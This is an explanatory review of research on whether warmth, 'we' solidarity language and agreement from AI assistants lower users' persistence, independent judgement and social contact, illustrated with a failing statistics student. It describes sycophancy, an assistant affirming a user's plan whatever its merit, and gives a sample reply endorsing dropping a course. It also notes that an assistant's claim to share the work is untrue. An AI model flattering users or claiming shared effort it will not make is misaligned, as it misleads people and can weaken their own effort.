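# When AI Empathy and Solidarity Lower People's Own Effort

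## What warmth, solidarity and effort mean here

When someone tells an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude about a setback, the answer often includes sympathy, praise or a phrase like "we'll get through this together" alongside the information. Researchers have started to ask whether this makes people do less for themselves, such as by giving up on a task sooner, leaving a quarrel unmended, thinking a problem through less, or turning less to friends and family. Many people could be affected, since surveys suggest that nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for socioemotional support or mental health advice, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

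The evidence so far is mixed, partly because "warmth" in everyday speech covers several things that an experimenter could vary separately.

### One failed test, four replies

Suppose a student tells an assistant that they failed a statistics test and want to drop the course. Here are four replies it might give.

- Neutral: "Redo the questions you missed without your notes, and take the ones you still can't do to your teacher."
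- Warm: "I'm sorry, that's a horrible result to get, and it makes sense that you feel like quitting. Redo the questions you missed without your notes, and take the ones you still can't do to your teacher."
- Solidarity: "We're in this together, and we'll get through this course. Redo the questions you missed without your notes, and take the ones you still can't do to your teacher."
- Warm, and in favour of dropping out: "I'm sorry, that's a horrible result to get, and it makes sense that you feel like quitting. Dropping the course is the right decision. If you do stay, redo the questions you missed without your notes, and take the ones you still can't do to your teacher."

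Warmth is the care, sympathy or encouragement that a reply expresses, apart from the information it gives or whether it agrees with the user. The neutral and warm replies give identical advice, so if one group of students studied more than the other, the sympathy would be the likely cause. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) lists the usual ingredients as simulated enthusiasm, sympathy, recognition of the user's feelings, and encouragement to believe in oneself. Saying "It makes sense that you feel like quitting" accepts the feeling without taking a position on the plan, though a tired student could easily hear it as permission. Users may perceive a reply differently from how its designer meant it, so *SENSE-7* (2025), a scheme for measuring empathy in AI conversations, defines an AI's caring by how it looks to the user. For the same reason, careful experimenters run a manipulation check,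 which tests whether participants noticed the intended difference.

Solidarity language places the AI on the user's side or in the same situation. The solidarity reply contains no sympathy, but it adds the suggestion that somebody else is also working to pass the course. That is untrue in any ordinary sense, since the assistant will not be sitting the resit. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made a similar distinction in remarks reported by the magazine Nautilus. She said a chatbot can take another person's perspective and signal a wish to relieve their pain, but when it says it shares your experience, "it's just faking it".

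The last reply adds agreement. Sycophancy means affirming a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it. Dropping the course might be sensible, but one message isn't enough to tell, and a sycophantic assistant would approve either way. It could also do this without warmth, by replying only "Dropping the course is the right decision." If students who got the last reply dropped the course more often than students who got the neutral one, the obvious explanation would be that the assistant had told them to. Much of the evidence on "warm" AI has this problem of mixing warmth with agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by giving all their assistants the same instructions on tone and varying only how they responded to the user's views. Their results are therefore about agreement and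 cannot settle much about warmth.

None of the four replies does any of the student's work. Attaching worked solutions would be instrumental support, meaning help that does part of the task, and an assistant could give it in any tone.

### Kinds of support

Research on support between people uses more specific terms. Cutrona and Suhr's Social Support Behavior Code sorts 23 supportive behaviours into five kinds. *Exploring How People Affected by Methamphetamine Exchange Social Support Through Online Interactions* describes the code as widely used. The table applies the five kinds to the student, with definitions close to those in *Mapping Peer Support in Antidepressant Discussions on Reddit*.

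| Kind of support | What it consists of | For the student |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Advice, facts, another way to see the situation | "Redo the questions you missed" |
| Emotional | Understanding, sympathy, care | "I'm sorry, that's a horrible result" |
| Esteem | Validation, recognition of strengths | "You passed calculus after a worse start" |
| Network | An offer to be there, or a reminder of people who are | "We're in this together", or "Could your study group help?" |
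| Tangible (instrumental) | Doing or providing part of what the person needs | Worked solutions to the test |

Warmth is mostly emotional and esteem support. Solidarity language is closest to network support, but that category is too broad here. In one of the two examples in its row, the AI offers itself as company, and in the other it sends the student to other people. These would probably have quite different effects on whether the student calls anyone.

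These kinds of support also overlap. *Social support and psychological well-being in younger and older adults* treats emotional and esteem support as the same thing, and notes that people who show care usually also offer advice or practical help. This makes evidence from human relationships difficult to apply to AI. A kind teacher probably also explains things, so it is hard to tell from a survey whether the kindness or the explanations helped the student.

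### Kinds of effort, and when less of it is fine

Effort is what a person does towards a goal, and at least five kinds matter here. Persistence on a task is the easiest to measure. It is how long the student stays with a hard problem, and researchers often record it as how rarely people skip or quit. Work towards a goal continues over weeks and includes hours of revision or classes attended. Independent judgement is whether the student weighs up for themselves the reasons for staying or leaving. Contact with people would include visiting the teacher or calling a friend. Repairing a conflict, if the student had snapped at a study partner after the test, would take an apology or at least an awkward conversation.

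These can change in different directions. A student who drops a course they were never going to pass shows less persistence and perhaps better judgement. Observers can also disagree about what counts as effort. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) examined people who used AI to work out what to say to others. Most of them saw using it as evidence of effort and commitment to the relationship, because finding the right message took time and thought. Someone who counted only the words they typed themselves would have recorded a lack of effort.

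Displacement is a fall in the user's own effort that the support causes, compared with a neutral reply that gives the same help. Comparing a warm assistant with no assistant would not isolate the effect of the support, because the student without an assistant also goes without the advice.

Displacement isn't always bad. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for an online mental health community, participants said the tool made supportive messages less of a strain to write. Several people who mostly read and rarely posted said they became more willing to reply, so less effort per message may have led to more contact with people, though they reported only willingness. The saving also depended on the draft being close to what the person wanted to say. Sparing an exhausted student from recopying their notes at midnight seems similar, since nobody learns much statistics from recopying.

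Other effort is worth something in itself. Students get better at solving problems by working through them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI help did worse without it afterwards and gave up more readily. Liu suggests this happens because immediate answers deprive people of the experience of working through difficulty. The finding concerns answers, not tone, but it shows the kind of loss that would make displacement harmful. Responsibility is the other clear case. An apology is valuable partly because it is hard to make, and it loses some of that value if the difficulty is removed.

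### Two opposed predictions

Self-determination theory, probably the most influential account of motivation in education research, predicts that warmth will raise effort. Ryan and Deci set it out in 2000 in *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being*. The theory holds that people take more interest in what they do and persist longer when their surroundings meet three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected and cared for). For example, students who saw their teachers as cold and uncaring showed lower intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

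A warm reply can serve all three needs at once. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) lists accepting a person's feelings as support for autonomy, expressing confidence in their abilities as support for competence, and friendliness and care as support for relatedness. In its meta-analysis, which pooled 881 samples from earlier studies, relatedness support correlated at .42 with intrinsic motivation and at .25 with performance. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 6% for relatedness support and performance. For academic performance alone, the correlation was .13, so the shared variation was under 2%.

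These numbers support the prediction less than they seem to, because they are correlations and motivated students may attract warmer treatment. Ryan and Deci, who developed the theory, also note that people happily do many things alone, so close support may not be necessary, and that feeling competent raises intrinsic motivation only when a sense of autonomy comes with it. *Pathways to Student Motivation* (Bureau et al., 2021) found that competence predicted students' self-determined motivation best, followed by autonomy and then relatedness. By that ordering, our student would gain more from evidence that they can do the problems than from sympathy about the ones they missed.

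Research on social support leads to a similar prediction. Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, asked whether support benefits people in general or mainly protects them from the effects of stress. If it mainly protects them, warmth should matter most on stressful days, like the day the test comes back. *Source of Strength and Relational Catalyst Support* summarises a later model in which close relationships provide both a safe haven in hardship and a secure base from which people pursue goals and learn new things. In this model, comfort lets a person go back out into the world. Some researchers have applied this reasoning to machines. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* proposes that responsive, human-like AI companions may satisfy the same three needs, though its data come from a single point in time and cannot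 show cause and effect.

The displacement view predicts the reverse, that comfort replaces action. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls this "emotional offloading" and compares it to students who let AI write their essays and never learn to write. The Association for Psychological Science article adds that loneliness, though unpleasant, pushes people to look for company. A bad mark might likewise push a student to revise, and comfort that eases the disappointment could also weaken that push. The article raises displacement as a worry but gives no measurements to support it, and Ong's example is an AI that "tells me what I want to hear", which involves agreement as well as comfort.

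The two views could both be right about different people or different kinds of effort. But they conflict on whether the warm reply would lead the same student to revise more or less that week than the neutral one.

What a warm reply praises can also bias an experiment. In a post for Springer Nature Communities, *Do people want empathy from AI?*, researchers imagine an academic whose paper a journal has just rejected, and ChatGPT replies that "you're doing great by continuing to push forward, even when it's tough". That reply is warm, but it also praises persistence, so an experiment that used it would test encouragement to persist as much as sympathy.

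### Why people respond socially to software

Both predictions assume that a kind word from a program affects people somewhat as a kind word from a person does. The case for this dates to the 1990s, when Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues developed the idea that "computers are social actors". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them, and favoured computers on their own team, even while denying that a computer deserved such treatment. The team result suggests that people may also respond to solidarity language from a program. Reeves and Nass argued that these responses are automatic because human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures gave off rich social signals.

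People's social responses to computers may not be as automatic as early researchers thought. In the original politeness study, people rated a computer tutor more favourably when the tutor itself asked for the rating than when an identical machine in the next room did. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure and found no difference. She suggested that the effect is limited to technology that is still new to people. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, still regard the core assumption as valid, with desktop computers as a possible exception. A plain desktop computer that avoids the word "I" is also very different from an assistant that says it is sorry.

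Broader evidence suggests the resemblance is partial. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies that compared artificial partners with human ones. People trusted both about equally, disclosed about as much to both, and felt similar rapport. But they behaved less generously and less morally towards the artificial partners, and held them less responsible for outcomes. So the student might find the assistant's sympathy about as comforting as a person's, yet feel little obligation to live up to the faith it expresses in them. The point about obligation is a guess, because the studies measured generosity through tasks like dividing money in economic games, and all 146 date from 2024 or earlier.

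### How to read an effect size

Studies in this field mostly report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study, people with a sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, and people with a neutral one at 5.70. Dividing the 0.19-point gap by the standard deviation, which was a little under one point, gives d = 0.20. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one from the higher-scoring group will have the higher score about 56% of the time at d = 0.2, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8, assuming bell-shaped scores, compared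 with 50% if there is no effect. Some papers report Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples and is interpreted the same way. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), a meta-analysis of text chatbots, put the effect of human-like cues on users' responses at g = 0.36, between small and medium.

Null results need the same care. Heyselaar's replication had 132 participants, enough to detect a medium effect four times out of five, and produced d = −0.03. That is strong evidence against the very large effect in the original study, which had ten people per group, but the true difference could still be up to about a third of a standard deviation in either direction. Detecting d = 0.2 with the same reliability takes nearly 400 people per group. Adding two sentences of sympathy to identical advice will probably have a small effect, if any, so a finding of "no significant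 difference" in a trial with fifty students per group is very weak evidence that the sympathy has no effect.

### Candidate mechanisms

The hopeful mechanism is that a student who feels cared for gains self-efficacy, the confidence that they can carry out a particular action, and studies more. In self-regulatory outsourcing, by contrast, people put less effort into a goal because someone else seems to be helping with it. Comfort might also affect how the student sees their ability, if they take "don't be too hard on yourself" to mean that nobody expected them to pass. Or it might relieve the discomfort that would have sent them back to their notes. Agreement can reduce effort too, because a person who hears that they were in the right has no reason to make amends. After a long, understanding exchange, the student may also reach conversational sufficiency, the feeling of having already talked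 the problem through enough, and never go to see the teacher.

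## Relying on a partner who shares the goal

"We'll get through this course" suggests to the failing student that passing is now a job for two. People who share a job often each do less of it, and the social psychologists Fitzsimons and Finkel, in *Outsourcing Effort to Close Others*, argued that much the same happens with private goals such as getting fit or passing exams. They called it self-regulatory outsourcing, and it runs roughly like this:

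1. A person with a demanding goal thinks of someone who helps with it.
2. The goal starts to feel partly taken care of.
3. The person relaxes their own effort and keeps the energy for something else.

Their example is a man called Benjamin, who wants to eat less junk food and whose wife Carla throws out any snacks in the house. When Benjamin thinks about Carla doing this, he feels less need to watch what he eats. He still wants to eat better, and he probably doesn't notice that he has eased off. Outsourcing is therefore different from losing interest in a goal, and researchers can tell the two apart by asking people both how much they care about the goal and how hard they plan to work toward it.

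Benjamin's reliance on Carla is reasonable. If she does empty the cupboards, he can use his self-control elsewhere, and Fitzsimons and Finkel expected that couples would often get more done overall this way. But this only works if the partner provides the help, and an AI assistant that can explain regression at any hour still can't take the exam for the student.

### The original experiments

*Outsourcing Self-Regulation* (Fitzsimons and Finkel, 2011) reports three online experiments in which people wrote about their romantic partner. The experimenters varied the writing topic in each one.

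According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?*, the 52 women in Experiment 1 each gave an example of how their partner helped them, either with health and fitness or with their career. The women who wrote about health planned to spend less time and effort on it in the coming week than the others did. Both groups said they cared about their health to a similar degree, as outsourcing predicts. The difference in planned effort was larger among women who had just done a tiring task, retyping a paragraph without certain vowels. Fitzsimons and Finkel took this to mean that people lean on a partner most when their own willpower is low, though the idea that willpower is a limited supply has since had its own replication problems.

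Experiment 2 measured behaviour. In it, 74 students wrote about their partner's help with either their studies or a recreational goal, or about something they liked about their partner. They then had an enjoyable word puzzle to do, followed by a difficult exercise that would supposedly improve their test-taking, and they could divide their time between the two as they wished. The exercise did not exist, and the program cut off the puzzle after seven minutes. Students who had written about help with their studies spent longer on the puzzle than the other two groups, but only when the instructions had warned that the puzzle would drain the energy they needed for the exercise.

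Experiment 3 used the health question with 90 women and again included a group who wrote about something they liked. Women who thought about help with health planned to spend less time on their health than either of the other groups. Within the health group, those who planned to do least also reported the strongest commitment to their relationship. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that relying on someone can be pleasant, and that people may feel warmly towards a helper who is making them try less hard.

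The groups who wrote about something they liked, with answers such as "he is the love of my life", showed no sign of outsourcing. In Experiment 3, Fitzsimons and Finkel noticed that women in the career group often described emotional support, such as a partner who "stands by me". Help with fitness was more practical and not always kind. One partner minded the baby during gym sessions, and another gave a bad look when his partner ate too much. Effort fell after people thought about practical help with the goal in question, but not after they thought about affection alone. If this carries over to AI, a sentence of sympathy would not start outsourcing, but a claim to share the work might.

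The problem is that these experiments are small. Splitting 52 women into four groups leaves 13 in each, and an experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only very large differences. The original study's effect size works out to about d = 1.2, and effects that large usually shrink in replications.

### A replication that found the reverse

Briskin, Kopetz and colleagues tried again with 850 people across three studies in *For Better or for Worse?* (published online in 2017 and in print in 2019). Fitzsimons was a co-author, so the attempt was not hostile.

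Study 1 was a preregistered repeat of the 2011 health experiment with 210 women. Participants rated their planned time and effort from 1 (much less than usual) to 5 (much more than usual). The average was 3.37 among women who had thought about their partner's help with health and 2.94 among those who had thought about help with their career, a difference of d = 0.47 in the opposite direction to the original. The career group planned about a normal week, and the health group planned slightly more. Study 2 repeated the procedure with 337 women, and the averages were 3.35 for the health group and 3.08 for the career group (d = 0.33).

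In Study 1, the boost appeared only among the tired women (3.59 versus 2.81), who should have reduced their effort most according to the 2011 explanation. In Study 2, tiredness made no clear difference, so it is probably best to ignore the findings on tiredness in both papers.

Thinking about help also raised women's commitment to the goal, measured by how important they said their health was and how much they cared about their progress. In Study 1, commitment averaged 5.74 on a seven-point scale, versus 5.23 in the comparison group. Briskin and colleagues' analysis suggested that commitment explained part of the effect on planned effort, since more committed women planned to do more. This is a reasonable account, but the women answered the questions about commitment and plans in one sitting, and the researchers didn't vary commitment separately. Planning a good week might equally have made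 women say that their health mattered to them.

The replication has two other weaknesses. The researchers had to drop many participants who didn't follow the instructions, including 92 in Study 2 who got the retyping task wrong. More of them came from the tired groups, so the participants left in each group may have differed from the start. The studies also measured only intentions, and planning to exercise more takes no effort. None of them repeated the puzzle experiment, which is the only behavioural evidence for outsourcing in the 2011 paper.

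Study 3 is the most relevant to the question of warmth because it separated emotional from instrumental support. In it, 303 men and women were asked for an example of either something concrete their partner did to help with a health goal, or how their partner was emotionally supportive and said things that helped. Planned effort was almost identical after instrumental support (4.99) and emotional support (5.03), and a large difference in either direction is unlikely (d = 0.04, 95% interval about −0.2 to 0.3). The paper describes the scale as ending at 5, which is presumably a slip, because scores this spread out could not average near 5 on such a scale. Women reported more commitment after thinking about instrumental support than emotional support (6.41 against 6.02), while men showed no reliable difference.

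Briskin and colleagues concluded that instrumental support matters more than emotional support for pursuing goals. That conclusion seems too strong, because planned effort did not differ between the two and the commitment result held for only one sex. The study also had no control group, as they acknowledge, so emotional support could have raised planned effort, lowered it or had no effect. The instructions asked for emotional support that helped advance the goal, which excludes comfort that makes someone feel better without advancing it.

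### Help as progress and help as commitment

To reconcile the two sets of results, Briskin and colleagues borrow a distinction from earlier research on goals by Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar, between seeing an action as progress toward a goal and seeing it as a sign of commitment to the goal. Suppose Jill wants to be healthier and her partner Jack cooks healthy dinners. If Jill counts the dinners as progress, she can feel that she has done enough for her health this week and skip the gym to catch up on work. If she takes them as a sign of commitment, being healthy seems important and within reach, so she goes to the gym as well.

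This theory fits both papers, but it would fit almost any result. The 2011 and 2017 experiments used similar participants and nearly the same instructions, and the theory doesn't explain why one group would have seen progress and the other commitment. Neither paper measured whether people felt they had made progress. The simplest explanation is that the early experiments were too small and their result on planned effort was partly or wholly chance. The larger studies are better evidence on planned effort, so the case for outsourcing is weaker than it would seem from the 2011 paper alone.

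The distinction still gives a testable prediction about an assistant's replies. "We've broken the back of this now, well done" and "You've kept going for six weeks, so this obviously matters to you" are about equally warm, but the first emphasizes the student's progress and the second their commitment. If Fishbach and Dhar's distinction applies here, the student should revise less that evening after the first reply than after the second. A trial that compared only "warm" with "neutral" replies could average the two effects together and show no difference.

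### When the AI's answers stop

Some of the clearest evidence on how reliance on AI affects effort comes from experiments in which the AI could do the whole task. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported three such experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In Experiment 1, people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded, so they could get a solution just by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. Pay did not depend on the score, and anyone could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

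Experiment 2 repeated this with improvements, and Experiment 3 used reading comprehension questions like those on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The table gives the results for the last three problems, when nobody had help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI / without AI | Skipped, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
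| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that test without knowing any arithmetic. So the group without AI lost 43 of its 163 members, mostly its weakest, while the AI group lost only 6 of 191. Experiment 2 fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap between the groups in solving problems fell from d = 0.45 to d = 0.20. The gap in skipping problems fell from d = 0.27 to d = 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from chance even with 585 people.

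The average in Experiment 2 may hide a difference between people who used the AI in different ways. About 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later skipped 13% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification skipped only 5%, slightly less than the 7% among people who never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions. But people chose how to use the AI, and someone who wants to finish quickly will both ask for answers and skip problems. An experiment that assigned people to get either hints or answers would show whether the type of help affects how often they skip.

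Experiment 3 found a clear difference in skipping (d = 0.42). Here the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, reasoning that nobody could have read the texts that quickly. That seems sensible, but the measure then includes careless guessing as well as openly giving up.

The participants in Experiment 1 skipped less than the comparison group while they had the AI, and more once it was gone. This does not quite fit outsourcing, in which people relax while help is available, as Benjamin does when Carla is around. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work starts to feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Another possibility is that losing the AI without warning annoyed people. The comparison groups in Experiments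 2 and 3 also lost a sidebar, but theirs held only worked examples or reading tips, which people would not miss much.

The experiments varied access to answers, and everyone in the AI group had the same assistant with the same friendly greeting, so the results are not evidence about the effect of warmth.

### Loafing beside robots and AI teammates

Outsourcing concerns a person's own goal, while social loafing is the related tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) note in *Lean back or lean in?* that people in human teams loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a colleague is performing well, and when their own work duplicates the colleague's. At least the last two conditions often hold when people work with a capable AI assistant.

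Cymek and colleagues tested whether people put in less effort when they work with a robot. They had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after an industrial robot arm had supposedly checked the same boards. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three rounds and then missed five in the last. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered nearly all of each board, took similar amounts of time, and said they had tried hard. Those working after the robot had apparently paid less attention as they searched.

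That matters for AI assistants, because apps can easily record time on task, and here that measure would have shown no loss of effort. One could also describe the students' behaviour as reasonable trust in a robot that had been right 72 times in a row. Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls. Output did not drop when they worked with a robot, although they tended to report less effort.

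Results with software partners vary. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), people who were trying to avoid losses cut their effort sharply once an AI helper joined them, mainly by no longer fine-tuning their choices. Only people who were pursuing gains and knew the value of the best possible choice did not cut back significantly. Perhaps people find it harder to reduce their effort when they can see how far they are from the best result.

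*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found something like the opposite in a task where teams steered through a series of rings, with each member controlling part of the movement. People with an AI teammate made more control movements than people in all-human teams, even though the AI was about as active as a human in the same role. The researchers suggest that people were asserting control or making up for what they saw as the AI's failings. The teams with an AI also performed worse, so the extra movements were not necessarily useful.

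How prominently an interface presents an AI may also affect how much people loaf. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) compared interfaces that gave an AI more or less prominence in a discussion between two people. The discussant with less flexible preferences reported less loafing when the AI joined as part of a "Roundtable" than when it sat at the periphery or in a breakout space. For the discussant with more flexible preferences, reported loafing did not differ significantly. The study relied on self-reports, and the circuit-board students' reports of their effort were a poor guide to how carefully they had searched.

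None of these studies varied how warm the AI or robot was, but warmth might reduce loafing. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out that handing work to a colleague has social drawbacks, which people largely avoid when they hand it to an AI. If an assistant is friendly enough to feel like a colleague, people might be slightly more reluctant to dump work on it. This is speculation, and people's weaker sense of obligation towards artificial partners counts against it.

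### Partners who make people try harder

A partner can also raise effort. In the 1920s the German psychologist Otto Köhler observed that when a team can do only as well as its weakest member, that member may work harder than they would alone. *Effects of the Interactive Features of Virtual Partner on Individual Exercise Level* attributes this partly to the weaker member's sense that the team cannot succeed without them. People loaf in the opposite situation, when somebody else's work makes their own unnecessary.

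Irwin, Feltz and Kerr (2013), in *Silence is Golden*, used this effect to test encouragement. They asked 115 students to hold five plank exercises for as long as they could, then repeat them. Some did the second round alone. Others did it with a partner on a video link who seemed fitter than they were, and the team's score on each exercise depended on whoever quit first. The partner was actually a recording, which stayed silent for some students and for others said things like "you can do it" and "keep it going" about every 15 seconds.

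People who exercised alone held the planks for 42 seconds less in the second round than in the first, summed over the five exercises, presumably because they were tired. People with a silent partner held them for 54 seconds longer, and people with an encouraging partner for 19 seconds longer. Encouragement therefore removed more than half of the improvement, although people with an encouraging partner still did much better than people who exercised alone.

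Irwin and colleagues suggest that the encouragement lowered effort by making the partner seem less capable, rather than through its warmth. Students who heard it rated their partner as only slightly more capable than themselves, 5.6 on a nine-point scale, while students with a silent partner gave a rating of 7.2. Those who heard the encouragement may have thought the partner was struggling and saying "you can do it" to himself or herself. Encouragement did not change how capable the students felt, so it doesn't seem to have made them complacent. The design also has a flaw, because not all of the students were randomly assigned to their groups. The researchers took much of the data on silent partners from an earlier study and added the encouragement group later, though results from the two periods looked similar where they could compare them.

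Later work weakens the finding further. Max (2014), in *Communication Effects on Exercise Duration of Weaker Group Members with Virtually-Present Partners*, tested 240 students in five conditions and concluded that encouragement from a stronger partner did not change the Köhler effect. People without a partner did better with an encouraging voice than in silence. Max, Feltz and colleagues (2018), in *Is silence really golden?*, also compared "you can do it" with "we can do it" in an experiment with 280 students. An AI trial could use this comparison directly, because the two phrases offer the same encouragement and differ only in who is supposed to do the work.

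Software-generated partners can also produce the Köhler effect. Samendinger, Forlenza and Winn found in *Introductory dialogue and the Köhler Effect in software-generated workout partners* that middle-aged adults persisted considerably longer with a more capable computer-generated partner. Getting to know the partner first through an interactive introduction made no significant difference, so the structure of the task seems to have mattered more than rapport.

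Our student's course has neither structure by default, since no team score depends on the student. But an assistant's wording could suggest either. "We'll get through this" leaves open who will do the work, and a tired student may take it to mean that the AI will do it for them. "I can explain anything you like, but the exam depends on you" tells the student that their effort is indispensable, and an assistant can say it just as kindly.

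### A chatbot that says "we"

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, compared warmth and solidarity language in a chatbot while trying to keep the substance of its advice constant. The study is small and deserves modest weight, but few others separate the two.

The 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report her boss for misstating expenses. They marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then argued for a position 15 to 20 points away from theirs. The neutral version wrote impersonally and never addressed the participant. The warm version addressed the participant as "you" in a caring tone, and the solidarity version used "we" and "us" to present the dilemma as one they were thinking through together. Participants could reply before giving a final answer.

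Oleksa measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) / (first answer − advice)

Someone who starts at 40, hears advice of 60 and finishes at 45 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, for a score of (40 − 45) / (40 − 60) = 0.25. The average scores were 0.19 for the neutral chatbot, 0.26 for the warm one and 0.14 for the one that said "we", but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 36 people per group, the study could detect only large effects.

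The manipulation check also failed. People rated the neutral chatbot as slightly warmer than the warm one (4.4 against 4.0 out of 7), and the three groups felt almost equally that they and the chatbot were facing the situation together. Yet the chatbot had followed its instructions, using "we" nearly twice per hundred words in the solidarity version and never or almost never in the others. Oleksa suggests that people may be so used to friendly chatbots that they didn't notice the differences, or that they may have forgotten them by the time they answered the final questions.

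Oleksa found a hint that warmth affects unsure people more. Among participants with below-median confidence in their first answers, those with the warm chatbot moved 0.28 of the way towards its advice and those with the neutral one moved 0.11 (d = 0.74). But this was one of around sixteen such comparisons, and it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The result is a reason to run another study on unsure people, who are also likely to be the ones asking an assistant for reassurance.

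Taking advice also doesn't necessarily mean making less effort, since a person might change their mind after thinking hard. The only sign of effort in the thesis suggests that people made more of it with the warm chatbot. They typically exchanged three turns with it and one with each of the others, and as a group they wrote more than twice as many words to it, though that could be reasoning or just chat. More importantly for outsourcing, the dilemmas belonged to fictional characters, so participants had no goal of their own to leave to the chatbot.

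## Comfort that signals low expectations

Students can also draw conclusions about themselves from how others react to their failures. If a teacher responds to a bad test with pity instead of annoyance, the student may suspect that the teacher never expected them to pass. Revising then seems less worthwhile because it's unlikely to change the result. This differs from outsourcing because the student isn't counting on anyone else to do the work.

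The psychologist Bernard Weiner explained the reasoning in 1985 as part of a general theory of motivation. People tend to feel angry about a failure they think the person could have avoided, for instance by working harder. They tend to feel pity when they think the cause was outside the person's control, such as a lack of ability. The person who failed can infer the cause from the emotion. In Weiner's example, a boy plays badly in a baseball game. If people pity him, he becomes more likely to believe he is no good at baseball. He thinks ability stays the same, so he expects to fail again, feels ashamed and stays at home for the next game.

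Experiments support the second half of this account, in which the boy's belief affects his behaviour. Weiner reviewed training programmes in which researchers persuaded people who blamed their failures on low ability to blame a lack of effort, a poor strategy or a temporary obstacle instead. These people then persisted longer. Whether an assistant's warmth could reduce effort in this way depends on whether sympathy makes people doubt their ability.

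### Sympathy as a cue to low ability

Weiner based that step on a 1984 study by Sandra Graham of what Black and white children infer from sympathy and anger. Graham and George Barker later found that other kinds of kindness can have the same effect. According to NRC/GT's *Avoid the Appearance of Unsolicited Help*, a guide for teachers, pupils interpreted sympathy after poor work, praise for an easy task and unrequested help as signs of low ability. Classmates who watched a pupil get unrequested help also thought the pupil was less capable. A user who asks an AI assistant for help is in a different position, but assistants also give unrequested hints and praise ordinary questions.

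Later work supports the basic idea, but suggests that the effect depends on how people interpret the pity. In two experiments reported in *Brief Research Report* (2019), participants considered a teacher who responded to a failure with either pity or anger. They inferred low ability from the pity when they took it to mean that the teacher blamed the failure on low ability. But someone could easily take "I'm sorry, that's a horrible result to get" as a comment on how disappointing the result is. *A Systematic Review of Teachers' Causal Attributions* also cites evidence that sympathy after failure can lower students' motivation and performance by implying that they lack ability.

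The evidence on anger is mixed, though Weiner's theory might seem to recommend some harshness. The same review cites findings that a teacher's anger can help students indirectly, by suggesting that they could have succeeded. But *Teacher attributions of student failure and teacher behavior toward the failing student* found that angry teachers tended to give up on helping the student improve.

*Teacher communications and student interpretations* (1994) is useful here because it tested the word "together". The researchers first asked 60 Israeli primary school teachers how they would respond to a failing pupil, and used the answers to write three replies. They then asked 178 children in the third and sixth grades to imagine a teacher giving one of these replies to a pupil of their own age:

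- A remark that the teacher expects better answers from this pupil.
- "Let's see if someone else can help out."
- An offer to show the pupil where they went wrong "so we can work out the answer together".

Children in both grades predicted the most future effort when the teacher offered to work out the answer together with the pupil. That reply expresses solidarity and offers help, but it also implies that the pupil can get to the answer. The third-graders expected less effort from a pupil whose teacher seemed angry, which is another reason not to prefer harshness. But the children were only guessing what an imaginary pupil would do, and the replies differed in more than one way.

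### Who comforts, and how students take it

Rattan, Good and Dweck (2012), in *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math*, studied both teachers and students. They began with the teachers, and distinguished people who think maths ability is fixed (an "entity theory") from people who think it can grow (an "incremental theory").

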